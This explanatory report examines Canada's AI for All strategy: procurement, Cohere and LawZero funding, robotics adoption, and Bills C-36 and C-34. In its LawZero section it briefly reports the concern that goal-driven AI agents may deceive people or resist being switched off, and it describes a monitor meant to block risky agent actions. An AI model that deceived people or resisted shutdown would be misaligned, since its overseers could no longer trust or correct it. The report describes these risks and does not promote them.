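ISED wants the federal government to be a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a large, dependable early buyer. For example, a small company that sells software for reviewing benefit applications may struggle to convince a German ministry to try it. If a Canadian department already uses the software regularly, the company has steady revenue and a customer that can vouch for it.

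Three measures are meant to support Canadian AI companies through government purchasing. The Buy Canadian policy gives domestic suppliers an advantage in federal purchasing. The Office of Digital Transformation is meant to help departments buy and deliver AI faster. The Prime Minister's Innovation Fellows Program will recruit technical specialists who can judge whether a product works before the government pays for it.

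The fellows could be the most useful of the three. A purchasing officer with no technical help has good reason to choose a famous American supplier, because nobody will blame him if the purchase goes wrong. A fellow could run a smaller company's software on 500 old files and compare its answers with the decisions staff made.

The Buy Canadian policy fits young companies less well. When it took effect in December 2025, it applied to contracts of $25 million or more, and the government planned to lower the threshold to $5 million in 2026. Few startups are ready for even a $5 million contract.

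The strategy sets no target for how much AI the government will buy from Canadian firms. Budget 2026's $1 billion for AI in the public service could go to foreign suppliers as well as Canadian ones. Ottawa already spends so much on American cloud services that it would have to change its purchasing a lot to support Canadian AI companies. The government's best-known agreement with one, signed with Cohere in August 2025, was a memorandum of understanding to look for uses of AI in the public service, not a purchase.

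### Cohere, the main bet

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Gomez had co-written the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Cohere sells its models only to businesses and governments, and specialises in customers with sensitive data, such as banks, hospitals and telephone companies. A bank can run a Cohere model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send customer records outside the bank.

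Federal support began well before AI for All. In December 2024, the government promised Cohere up to $240 million for computing power from the $2 billion compute plan. The later promise of up to $1.6 billion is larger than the entire Tech Growth Fund and equals more than two-thirds of all the new money that can be added up in the strategy.

The size of the government's stake in Cohere will depend on the company's valuation. Investors valued Cohere at about US$7 billion (nearly $10 billion) in September 2025. At that valuation, $1.6 billion spent entirely on new shares would have bought about 14 per cent of the company.

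Cohere is Canadian-run but has foreign shareholders. Its 2025 investors included the Canadian firms Radical Ventures and Inovia, the federally owned BDC, and the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Through BDC, the federal government already owned AI shares before the strategy, although it has usually supported companies through grants, loans and private venture funds.

ISED's description of Cohere as operating "at the frontier of AI" is generous. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have far more money and computing power. Cohere competes mainly on privacy and control. A somewhat weaker model may be good enough for a bank that wants to summarise loan files on its own servers, but for a team writing complex software or looking for new drugs, the difference could matter much more than where the company has its headquarters.

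There is still a reasonable case for supporting a company whose models trail the leading ones. ISED worries that dependence on foreign models gives other countries leverage, especially in defence. If an American supplier cut Canada off, a weaker model that kept working would be far more valuable than a better one Canada could no longer use. This argument is strongest for a limited set of government systems, and weaker as a reason to steer ordinary businesses towards Cohere.

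### LawZero has nothing to sell yet

ISED pairs Cohere with LawZero, a non-profit founded in Montréal in 2025 by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the government. Bengio worries that AI agents trained to pursue goals may deceive people or resist being switched off. LawZero is developing what he calls "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world and make predictions without goals of its own.

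One use of the system would be to check other companies' agents. Before an agent transferred money or deleted a database, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the risk was too high. The system would have to predict the consequences at least as well as the agent does, which would be difficult for a small organisation to achieve when the richest AI companies build the agents.

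LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect its research from commercial and political pressure. It has no shares for the Tech Growth Fund to buy, so it depends on grants and donations. ISED promises to support research on Canadian models "built with safety at their core" but doesn't specify an amount. The department also hopes that such work can be "scaled commercially", which could bring back some of the pressure LawZero was set up to avoid.

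### Should Ottawa pick champions?

Evan Solomon's main argument for taking equity is that Canadians should "share in the upside" of companies they help fund. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab agrees, and told The Logic that without a public share, the spending could look like a way to make founders and investors billionaires. ISED also points out that France, Japan and the United States now take stakes in technology companies.

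Several Canadian founders, including Shelby Austin of Arteria AI and Jack Newton of Clio, have expressed reservations about the government choosing winners, BetaKit reports. The Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for technology companies, would rather see public money go through private venture funds. Patrick Pichette of Inovia, however, has suggested that concentrating on fewer companies is a sound strategy. Inovia is an investor in Cohere, so it stands to gain from that approach.

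Canada's own record gives some support to both sides. In 1993, the federal government bought 8.5 per cent of the Hibernia offshore oil project after a private partner pulled out, and it has since earned its money back several times over. Quebec invested US$1 billion in Bombardier's C Series airliner in 2016 and lost most of it. Airbus took control of the programme, though workers near Montréal still build the plane.

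The closest precedent for Cohere is Element AI, a Montréal company that many people expected to become Canada's AI champion. It raised more than US$250 million, partly from Quebec's government and the province's public pension manager. In 2020 it sold itself to the American software company ServiceNow for about US$230 million. Element AI hadn't found enough customers to survive alone, so having public investors didn't keep it in Canada. Cohere has a more established business, but a government stake wouldn't protect it from a shortage of customers either.

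Buying Cohere's products would help with that, but The Deep Dive's *Canada To Fund AI Firms And Take Equity Stakes* warns that Ottawa could become both backer and buyer of the same companies. If a smaller Canadian rival did a job better than Cohere for half the price, choosing it would save a department money but could reduce the value of the government's own shares. Officials may well make the right choice, but the rival's investors will wonder whether it had a fair chance, and that could make it harder for the next Canadian AI company to raise money.

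## Why is robotics a priority sector, and what support does it get?

ISED expects robots to help Canadian factories cope with labour shortages, compete for production returning from abroad and make more defence equipment. Canadian factories use fewer robots than American or German ones. But the strategy reserves no money for robotics, so companies that make or buy robots have to apply to general AI and business programs, some of which suit them poorly.

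### What does a priority sector get?

ISED gives a reason for each of its five choices:

- **Health and life sciences:** Canada has strong research and a universal health system.
- **Energy and natural resources:** AI could improve extraction and help secure supplies of critical minerals for allies.
- **Transportation:** a huge country that depends on trade needs efficient logistics.
- **Agriculture:** precision farming could raise the yields of a major food exporter.
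- **Manufacturing and robotics:** factories face labour shortages and pressure to bring production home.

The government is supposed to concentrate its AI investment in these sectors. Health has gone first, with the $200 million mission and the first data projects. ISED promises more missions in the other priority sectors, but gives no order, dates or amounts.

The list of priority sectors is slightly inconsistent. ISED plans Workforce Alliances in "six priority sectors" but names only five, while Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) lists robotics separately from manufacturing and adds government services. Priority status makes robotics a candidate for funding but does not guarantee it.

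### How many robots do Canadian factories use?

The usual measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes it every year. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* gives the latest densities, for 2025, and IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* gives those for 2024. The numbers of new robots come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

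| | Density, 2024 | Density, 2025 | New robots in 2025 (approx.) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 | 30,000 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 | 25,000 |
| United States | 307 | 323 | 38,500 |
| **Canada** | **241** | **242** | **4,000** |
| China | 166 | 193 | 354,000 |
| World | 132 | 152 | 600,000 |

Canada's robot density is well above the world average and about level with the European Union's (240), but it is a quarter lower than that of the United States and about half that of Germany. Canada has roughly 1.8 million manufacturing workers, so matching the American density would take about 15,000 more robots. At the present rate, installing that many would take almost four years, even if none of the new robots replaced old ones.

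The five-year trend in robot density is a better guide than the change from one year to the next. South Korea's density fell by 13 per cent in a year when its factories installed 30,000 robots, and the world's rose by 15 per cent although the number of robots in use grew by only 9 per cent. Revised counts of workers probably explain much of this. Between 2020 and 2025, China's density rose by 147 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for North America. If China keeps up that pace, it will pass Canada's present level within two years.

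#### Car plants and everyone else

A national average for robot use can hide a big difference between car plants, which have used robots for decades, and other factories. Carmakers and their suppliers installed 63 per cent of Mexico's new robots in 2024, according to IFR (2025). In the United States they installed about 36 per cent in 2025, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Their share in China was 22 per cent, based on figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

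IFR's September release has no such split for Canada. Industry watchers quoted in Unpublished's *As AI moves into the physical world, is Canada missing the boat* (2026) say Canada lags especially outside the auto sector. If they are right, the density figures understate how far a Canadian food processor or furniture maker is behind its American competitors.

Only 2 per cent of Canadian companies use robots, but those companies account for 7.5 per cent of jobs and 11.5 per cent of sales, according to Statistics Canada figures in BetaKit's *Canadian Robotics Council creates committee to boost investment in domestic robots*. Their sales per worker are about 60 per cent higher than at other companies. Robots don't explain the whole difference. A car plant, for example, would have high sales per worker anyway, because it sells an expensive product made largely from parts it buys.

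### Do the government's reasons hold up?

The labour shortage argument for robotics is weaker than it was a few years ago. ISED cites "persistent labour shortages," but most Canadians faced a job market in 2026 where work was hard to find, especially for young people. Some factories may still struggle to find welders and machinists, and an aging workforce will make that worse.

Reshoring, the return of production from low-wage countries, could help or hurt Canada. IFR expects it to increase demand for robots in high-wage countries, where returning factories have to save on labour. However, those factories might go to the United States instead of Canada. IFR reported in 2025 that carmakers had cancelled many major investments because of policy uncertainty, and it predicted that Canadian robot installations would keep falling, but they rose by 5 per cent that year. The increase is mildly encouraging,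 though it isn't evidence that production is returning.

The better argument for robotics is competition. A Canadian parts maker that pays Canadian wages and sells to American customers has to keep its costs close to those of American rivals, who have a third more robots per worker. This would be true even if there were no labour shortage and no factories were returning.

Defence is the newest of the three reasons, and its strength depends on how much the government buys. A factory has good reason to automate if the army wants thousands of drones or a steady supply of ammunition, but little reason to do so for an order of 200 vehicles.

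### Why is physical AI harder than text?

Most factory robots repeat a fixed series of movements. A welding arm goes to the same point for every car door, so it misses the weld point if a door is five centimetres out of place. "Physical AI" means models that perceive the world through cameras and other sensors and then act on it through a machine. A robot with such a model could look into a bin of jumbled brackets, choose one, work out how to grip it, and adjust its fingers if the bracket slips. To do this, it has to sense and act many times a second.

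The first difficulty is a lack of training data. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text already online, but nobody has a comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to squeeze a bracket. Developers can collect examples by steering robots by hand, which is slow, or train them in simulation, which never quite matches real friction and wear.

Vention, a Montréal company that sells modular factory machines, hopes to get around this with data from its own customers. *Vention launches physical AI lab to make robots better at manufacturing* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the company's new lab has 16 researchers and will draw on tens of thousands of machines sold in North America and Europe since 2016. Joelle Pineau, who used to lead AI research at Meta, is an adviser. This could be a real advantage over a startup with ten robots, depending on what the machines recorded,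 since a log of conveyor speeds, for example, won't teach a robot to use its fingers.

Reliability is the other difficulty. A chatbot's user can ignore a bad sentence and ask again, but a robot's mistake could stop the line or break something. A robot that picks 600 parts an hour and succeeds 99 per cent of the time fails six times an hour, so one that looks excellent in a two-minute video can still be useless on a night shift. Friesen (2026) reports in *What a smarter factory robot still can't fix* that Vention itself says the hard part comes after the demo.

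Robotics technology is improving, and IFR expects better vision and easier programming to make robots affordable for new kinds of customers. This matters especially for small Canadian manufacturers, because a shop that makes 40 different products in small batches can't afford to reprogram a conventional robot for each one.

### Who builds robots in Canada?

Canada has a respectable group of specialists:

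- Clearpath Robotics and its OTTO Motors business, in Kitchener-Waterloo, make self-driving vehicles for research and factories.
- Avidbots makes robots that clean floors.
- Kinova makes robotic arms.
- Cellula Robotics makes underwater vehicles.
- MDA Space built the Canadarm2, the robotic arm on the International Space Station.
- Waabi, in Toronto, develops self-driving trucks.

Several of these firms helped set up the Canadian Robotics Council, an industry group, together with the National Research Council, the Canadian Space Agency, and McGill and Laval universities, according to the University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *New report and ecosystem data from the Canadian Robotics Council*. The Toronto institute and OTTO Motors initiated the council. The American company Rockwell Automation bought OTTO Motors and Clearpath in 2023, so robotics has the same problem with foreign buyers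 as the rest of Canadian technology.

ISED admits that physical AI needs more firms and more customers. It names one robotics company as an example, Sanctuary AI, which has had a difficult two years.

#### Sanctuary AI

Sanctuary was founded in Vancouver in 2018 to build general-purpose humanoid robots, which could in theory do any job designed for a person. It has raised more than $140 million. Its investors include the car-parts maker Magna, the telecom group BCE and a fund run by the federally owned BDC, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Robotics startup Sanctuary AI cuts jobs after two co-founders leave* (2024).

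Co-founder Suzanne Gildert left in 2024. Geordie Rose, another co-founder, left that November, reportedly forced out, and the company then laid off about 30 people. An interim chief executive ran it until Daniel Friedmann took over in June 2026, the month the strategy launched. Friedmann had led MDA for more than 20 years, including while it worked on the Canadarm2.

Sanctuary AI is now following a "new strategy" of selling more of its existing technology instead of continuing to prove that it works, according to BetaKit's *Robotics startup Sanctuary AI appoints former MDA exec as CEO*. Its next products are industrial-grade robot hands and machines that move items autonomously. The company is "preparing for" humanoids, which will come later.

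Sanctuary's retreat from humanoids to robot hands looks sensible. A factory can bolt a good robot hand onto an arm it already owns, whereas a humanoid also has to walk safely among people. Sanctuary's humanoid rivals also include Tesla and Figure AI, which have far more money. But the retreat leaves ISED's main example of Canadian physical AI still looking for a large market, and the company may need the later-stage capital that Canadian startups find hardest to raise.

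### Who measured Maya HTT's 17 per cent?

ISED's best evidence for the benefits of industrial AI comes from Maya HTT, a Quebec engineering and software company. ISED says the company's more than 200 industrial and physical AI deployments raised production-line throughput by an average of 17 per cent, with "more than 1,000 jobs created and maintained".

ISED doesn't say who measured the gain. It could be Maya HTT's own figure, and the company had an interest in a high number. ISED also doesn't say whether the average includes failed projects or what else changed on those lines. A factory that installs AI often fixes its worst bottleneck at the same time.

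A 17 per cent gain would be very good if it held up. A line that filled 1,000 bottles an hour would fill 1,170. If the factory can sell the extra bottles, it has a reason to keep everyone, but otherwise it could fill the same number as before in about 15 per cent fewer hours. The jobs figure doesn't show which happened, because "maintained" jobs could include those of anyone who still worked there afterwards.

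### What can a robotics firm apply for?

None of the strategy's specific commitments, called key actions, creates a robotics program or sets aside money for one. Only one contains the word "robotics", in a list of possible areas for cooperation with Japan. Robotics firms and their customers can still use several of the general programs.

| Program | Company that makes robots | Factory that buys robots |
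|---|---|---|
| LIFT loans | For improving its own operations | Yes, including for equipment |
| Regional AI Initiative | Yes, to bring AI products to market | Yes, to adopt AI |
| Compute Access Fund | Yes, to develop an AI product | No |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | Possibly, if it counts as an AI firm | No |
| SR&ED tax credit | Yes, for research | Only for its own research |
| Productivity Super-Deduction | On eligible equipment | On eligible equipment |

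Compute subsidies are less useful to a robot maker than to a company like Cohere. A robot maker needs computing power to train its models, but it also has to pay for motors, test space, technicians and a stock of unsold machines. The Tech Growth Fund would suit those costs better if its managers are willing to back hardware.

Programs labelled "AI" may also leave out ordinary robots. The Canadian Robotics Council thinks current robots are well suited to smaller manufacturers, but that firms have few local success stories to learn from and don't understand what robots could do for them. A conventional arm that stacks boxes may do more for a small food plant than an experimental one that learns. LIFT and the tax deduction can help pay for the conventional arm, but an AI grant might not.

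Japan could be a useful partner, since it has 452 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and some of the world's leading robot makers. ISED says only that Japan "offers opportunities" in robotics, industrial AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, through a joint economic committee. Private investors have moved faster, and the venture arm of Zeon, a Japanese corporation, invested an undisclosed sum in Sanctuary in May 2026.

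### Could defence pay for it?

The government released the $6.6 billion Defence Industrial Strategy earlier in 2026 to help smaller Canadian companies sell to the military. ISED ties AI for All to that strategy by promising that investments in the priority sectors will favour "dual-use" applications, which have both civilian and military uses. A vehicle that carries pallets across a warehouse could carry supplies across a base, and an underwater robot that inspects pipelines could look for mines.

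Robotics fits this description better than most AI software does, so the defence link may help the industry more than anything in the AI strategy. The Department of National Defence already runs a contest for robot makers, which helloDarwin's *Robot Round-up* describes. Competitors bring their robots to a test site, and a committee awards funding based on the results and their written proposals. Testing the robots in person is a good way to check that they work as well as they appear to in videos.

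The Canadian Robotics Council has also promoted dual-use work. Its 2025 panel, *The Dual-Use Robotics Advantage*, was about moving technology in both directions between military and civilian customers while keeping the public's trust. That may be hard. Military buyers often take years to sign a contract, so a startup with 18 months of cash could spend most of it waiting for one defence order. Export controls can also limit where a company sells the same machine afterwards, and some engineers don't want to build weapons.

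### Does Canada need a separate robotics strategy?

Canadian roboticists have asked for a national robotics strategy since at least 2020, when the University of Toronto's Robotics Institute proposed one, according to the institute's *Robotics experts gather in Toronto to chart the sector’s future*. The Canadian Robotics Council, founded in 2023, took up the proposal. Its 2024 report asked the federal government to put adoption and worker training first, according to Kronfli's *Robotics skills-training can tackle productivity crisis*. In April 2026 the council created a committee to boost investment in domestic robots. In EMSNow's *What is Canada’s level of robotics readiness?*, the council's chief executive, Hallie Siegel, gives Canada a C+ for robotics readiness and blames a lack of support rather than talent.

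IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's success in robotics to a national strategy it began ten years ago. Its new five-year plan directs AI research towards physical uses. But China also has the world's largest electronics industry, which bought 27 per cent of the country's new robots in 2025, so China would have installed many robots under almost any policy. Denmark may be a more useful model for a country of Canada's size. Its robotics cluster in Odense grew out of cooperation between researchers, companies, a trade union and the local government.

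Canadian businesses were still slow to use AI years after the country's 2017 AI strategy, which is a reason not to expect too much. But that strategy mainly funded research, while the roboticists are mostly asking for help with adoption.

AI for All makes robotics a priority, as the council requested, but leaves out the practical measures the council also wants: a library of successful robot installations, networks where firms can learn from each other, and incentives to train staff and upgrade equipment. The library would be cheap, and the government could pay for it through the Regional AI Initiative without waiting for a robotics mission. A plant manager would learn more from videos and cost figures from 50 Canadian factories, including a few where the robot didn't work out, than from another readiness questionnaire.

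## What laws has the government proposed, and what would they change?

The government has introduced two bills that would carry out part of the strategy's legal program, though neither is a general law on AI. Bill C-36 would give people more control over the data companies hold about them, and Bill C-34 would make social media and chatbot companies responsible for protecting children. Both would let a regulator impose large penalties, which Canada's current privacy law doesn't. Neither bill had passed by early December 2026. Bill C-36 can't take effect until Bill C-34 has passed and a new regulator exists, which may take until about 2030.

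### Where do the four promises stand?

The strategy makes four legislative promises. The last one concerns the Privacy Act, which governs how federal departments handle personal information.

| Promise | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New consumer privacy law | Bill C-36, tabled 15 June; apparently still at second reading in the House of Commons |
| Online safety law | Bill C-34, tabled 10 June; before a Commons committee |
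| Protection of elections from AI-made misinformation | Not among the harms Bill C-34 covers |
| Review of the Privacy Act | Not part of Bill C-36, which leaves the act almost unchanged |

The privacy bill has moved more slowly. The official record, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), showed no debate on it by late August. In mid-September it was still waiting for the fall session, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026).

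The online safety bill would do little to protect elections. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* explains that it covers the same seven categories of harmful content as Bill C-63, an earlier attempt that lapsed in January 2025. The categories are sexual exploitation of children, intimate images shared without consent, bullying of children, content that pushes children to harm themselves, hatred, violence and terrorism. A convincing fake video of a party leader conceding defeat on election morning would fall outside all seven.

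The Privacy Act gap matters more as the government uses more AI. Bill C-36 would give people a right to an explanation when a bank's algorithm turns them down, but it doesn't apply to federal departments, so it wouldn't help them when a department's software rejects their benefit claim.

### What would Bill C-36 change?

Bill C-36 would replace the privacy rules in the 2000 Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. This is the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace those rules. In *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026), the law firm Bennett Jones presents the bill as a continuation of AI for All.

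*Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) recognises a "fundamental right of privacy". The phrase is in the section on the law's purpose, so it would mainly guide how the regulator and the courts read the other sections. The same sentence also recognises companies' need to use personal information for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate, so both customers and companies could cite it in their favour.

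#### Consent

A customer's consent would count only if the company first told her, in plain language:

- what type of information it wants, and why;
- how it will collect, use or share it;
- what consequences she can reasonably expect;
- who else may receive it, by name or by type.

A company couldn't make its service conditional on users giving it more data than it needs. A flashlight app, for example, couldn't insist on seeing the user's contacts. Consent obtained by deception would be invalid.

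The consent rule would have many exceptions. A company wouldn't need consent for things a customer would expect, such as using her address to deliver a parcel. It could also rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the likely harm to her, if it first assessed the privacy risks and took reasonable steps to reduce them. It couldn't use either exception to influence her behaviour or decisions.

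The exception that matters most for AI lets a company use people's data without their knowledge for internal research and development, provided it first "de-identifies" the data, meaning it changes the data so that it no longer directly identifies anyone. Some risk of identification remains. A bank could remove the names from ten years of transactions and use them to develop a fraud detector without asking its customers. This is a reasonable compromise for fraud detection, but customers may object to a bank developing software that predicts who will accept a higher interest rate.

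#### Deletion

People could ask a company in writing to dispose of their information if the company had handled it illegally, if they had withdrawn their consent, or if the company no longer needed it to serve them. Disposing of it could mean deleting it or permanently anonymising it. The company wouldn't have to dispose of de-identified data.

A company could refuse some requests, for instance when deleting the data would hurt the company more than keeping it would hurt the customer. It would have to explain the refusal to the customer and report it to the regulator, which could then spot a company that refuses everybody.

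#### Children's data

The bill treats information about anyone under 18 as sensitive. A company would therefore need stronger security for it, would have to consider its sensitivity when deciding how long to keep it, and would find it harder to rely on implied consent. A company could refuse to delete an adult's information if deletion would damage the accuracy of data needed for an ongoing service, but it couldn't refuse to delete a child's information on that ground.

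Companies could still collect children's data. A game maker could record how long a 12-year-old plays each level if it had valid consent and an appropriate reason. Parents could exercise the child's rights, unless the child wanted to and was capable of doing so.

#### Data sent abroad

The bill would require companies to assess the privacy risks, and take steps to reduce them, before sending personal information outside Canada. It doesn't require them to store the information in Canada, so a clinic that sends records to a server in Virginia could keep doing so, with more paperwork.

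### What happens when an algorithm refuses a loan?

Suppose a woman in Hamilton applies online for a $20,000 car loan. The lender's software scores her application and refuses it within seconds.

Under PIPEDA, she can ask to see the information the lender holds about her and find out how the lender has used it. If it is wrong, she can have it corrected. But PIPEDA has no specific right to an explanation of an automated decision, so she might see her whole file and still not know why the lender rejected her application. She could complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can investigate and recommend a change but can't order one. To force the lender to act, she would have to go to the Federal Court.

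Bill C-36 would give her more information. The lender would have to publish a general account of how it uses automated systems for decisions like this. After the refusal, she could ask in writing for an explanation, and the lender would normally have 30 days to answer in plain language. It would have to tell her what type of information the system used, where that information came from, and the reasons or main factors behind the decision.

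Suppose the answer is that a credit bureau reported three missed payments, but she has never missed one. She could have the lender correct its record, then write to an employee who can review the decision. The bill requires the lender to let her make her case, but the right is weak after that. The employee doesn't have to reply by a certain date, rerun the application or change the result, so she could still end up without a loan.

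If the lender ignored her request, she could complain to the new regulator, which could order it to respond. But the regulator couldn't penalize the lender for ignoring the request, because the right to an explanation isn't on the bill's list of rules that carry a penalty. It probably could penalize a lender for failing to publish a general account of its automated decisions, since that duty is part of a broader transparency duty on the list. If so, a lender would face a bigger financial risk for a poor public account than for refusing to explain a decision to a customer. Parliament could fix this by adding the right to an explanation to the list.

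### Is the maximum $10 million or $25 million?

Rijo's headline gives a maximum of $10 million, while The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* gives $25 million. Both amounts are in the bill, but they apply to different things.

| | Administrative penalty | Fine for an offence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
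| Who imposes it | The regulator | A court, after a conviction |
| Examples | Collecting more data than necessary, weak security, ignoring a valid deletion request | Knowingly hiding a serious data breach, punishing a whistleblower, obstructing an investigation |

(For offences that prosecutors handle through the simpler summary procedure, the maximum fine is $20 million or 4 per cent.)

The lower maximum would therefore apply to most misuse of customer data. It would still be a major change, since PIPEDA's fines stop at $100,000 and cover only a few offences. A company with $50 billion in global revenue could face an administrative penalty of up to $1.5 billion. For a company with less than about $333 million in revenue, the maximum would be $10 million, which could bankrupt a small firm.

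The regulator probably wouldn't impose the maximum penalty. It would have to consider the firm's ability to pay, and it couldn't penalise a firm that showed it had taken proper care to avoid the breach. The maximum applies to a whole investigation, not to each customer affected. Customers who suffered a loss could sue for damages, but generally only after the regulator or a court had found that the firm broke the law.

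Knowingly defying one of the regulator's orders is an offence if the regulator made the order after a formal review. But if a company never asks for a review, the proposed order takes effect under a different section, and the offence, read literally, doesn't cover orders under that section. The regulator could still register the order with the Federal Court and enforce it there.

### Would the bill stop surveillance pricing?

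Surveillance pricing means using a person's data to set the price that person pays. An online shop might charge most people $200 for a child's car seat, but charge a woman $240 if her searches suggest her baby is due next week. An airline that raises its fares for everyone as a plane fills up isn't doing this, because the price doesn't depend on who is buying.

The government presented the bill as a way to deal with surveillance pricing, but the bill doesn't use the term. It appears in a government backgrounder, which gives "inappropriate surveillance pricing" as an example of an unfair use of data, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The word "inappropriate" implies that the government considers some surveillance pricing acceptable. Student discounts also use personal information to set prices, and few people would want to ban them.

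The regulator would have to apply a general test, under which a company could use personal information only in ways a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the customer had agreed to more. The factors include how sensitive the data is, whether the company has a legitimate business need, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit. The shop would probably fail the test because it used information about a pregnancy to charge more for a safety product. It could then face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of its revenue.

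Harder cases would be much less predictable. A hotel site might offer 10 per cent off to people who have looked at a room three times without booking. The discount uses their browsing history to influence their decision, but it also saves them money, while people who book straight away pay more without knowing it. A general test can cover new tactics like this, which a list of banned practices might miss. But shops and shoppers wouldn't know which tactics are allowed until the regulator publishes guidance or decides a few cases.

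### What would the online safety bill do?

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would regulate social media, AI chatbots, and other online services that cabinet decides pose a significant risk to children. Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced the bill on 10 June, when the Government of Canada (2026) said that parents couldn't face online harms alone.

Companies would have to protect children, act responsibly, be transparent and prepare digital safety plans. Social media companies would have 24 hours to remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, according to Gratton's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

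The 24-hour rule probably covers sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos, often made with AI. Bill C-63 included them in its category of intimate content shared without consent, and Bill C-34 revives that category. If so, a teenager whose classmates posted a fake nude picture of her could have it taken down within a day. Deepfakes used for fraud or politics would need a different law.

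Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* reports that the duties don't apply to private messaging features. This leaves a large gap, because the bill would do little to stop the picture spreading if the classmates shared it in a group chat instead. Covering private messages, however, might require companies to scan everyone's conversations.

#### Chatbots

The bill would be among the first Canadian laws to place safety duties directly on chatbot companies. These duties would include keeping chatbots from posing as humans and taking measures for users in crisis (DLA Piper, 2026). For example, if a 15-year-old told a chatbot that he wanted to die, the company might have to make sure the chatbot directed him to a helpline.

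These duties suit the risk better than the social media rules would. A company's own system generates its chatbot's replies, whereas people usually write the harmful posts on social media. The regulator could also more easily check whether a chatbot responds properly to a crisis, by testing it with a few hundred sample conversations.

#### The under-16 rule

Social media companies would not be allowed to give accounts to children under 16 unless their service qualified for an exemption, and some would also have to check users' ages. DLA Piper describes the prohibition as temporary. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that MPs from the governing party have begun calling it an "exemption model". The exemption is presumably meant to let platforms win back younger users by becoming safer.

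Vince Gasparro, a Liberal MP, told a roundtable in October that his "hope is that we don't have to ban anything" (Ahmed, 2026, *MP Vince Gasparro leads roundtable on Bill C-34*). A ban could be avoided if the regulator approved exemptions before the rule took effect. If the first approval took two years, teenagers would face a ban in the meantime.

Much of the bill's effect depends on regulations that cabinet hasn't written yet. Geist counts dozens of important questions that the bill leaves to those regulations. One MP replied that settling everything in the bill would make it 1,500 pages long, which Geist finds implausible. Technical details such as acceptable error rates for age checks belong in regulations, because they will change. But Parliament could add the main conditions for an exemption to the bill in a page or two, so that MPs would know what they were voting for.

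Age checks are the other main dispute. To find users under 16, a platform has to check adults too. Advocacy groups warn of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities, according to *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* (LeBrun, 2026). For example, a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband might have good reason not to give a website her identity card. Some government MPs also admitted during the debate that they had concerns about the checks.

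Others, including young people, have asked the government to strengthen the bill, according to Griffin's *‘Waiting too long’* (2026). On 1 December, Miller defended it before the Commons heritage committee, saying online hate has "real-world consequences". MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that the committee will change the bill.

### How would the Digital Safety Commission work?

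Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the online safety rules. Bill C-36 would then make it responsible for protecting privacy in the private sector and add "Data Protection" to its name. Cabinet would appoint its five full-time members and name one of them, other than the chairperson, as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner.

A privacy complaint would go through these stages:

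1. A customer complains, or the commissioner starts a case without a complaint.
2. The commissioner investigates, and can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.
3. The company can agree to fix the problem. If it doesn't, and the commissioner has reasonable grounds to believe that it broke the law, the commissioner issues a notice with a proposed order, a penalty or both.
4. The company or the customer can ask the commission to review the notice. The commissioner can't take part in deciding the review.
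5. Either side can appeal the result to the Federal Court.

For online safety, the commission could impose penalties of up to the greater of $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue for some breaches, and the greater of $20 million or 5 per cent of global revenue for others, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026).

#### Should the Privacy Commissioner lose this job?

The Privacy Commissioner has overseen private companies since PIPEDA took effect in 2001. Bill C-36 would transfer that role to a new body and leave the commissioner responsible for federal departments. BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”* describes the new body.

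OpenMedia, a digital rights group, welcomes the bill's stronger consent and deletion rights but wants the Privacy Commissioner to enforce them. Its *Fix Bill C-36* argues that the new commission would answer to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. It adds that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and safety regulators this way. Britain and Australia, for example, keep them separate.

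Under the bill, cabinet could choose any minister, not necessarily Solomon, as the responsible minister. If it didn't choose one, the minister of industry would be responsible. But the worry about independence is well founded. Both houses of Parliament have to approve a new Privacy Commissioner, and cabinet can remove one only if both houses ask it to. The clause on appointing the commission's members doesn't require Parliament's approval, and cabinet could remove a member "for cause" without asking Parliament. The commission would also have to consider economic growth, competition and innovation when it enforces the privacy law.

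The proposal includes some safeguards. Cabinet couldn't fire a commission member just for making an unpopular decision, and the Federal Court could overturn the commission's rulings. The new commissioner would also have much stronger tools than the Privacy Commissioner has now, but strengthening those tools doesn't require a new office. Bill C-27 would have kept the Privacy Commissioner in charge of investigations and had a separate tribunal impose the penalties (privacylawyer.ca, 2026).

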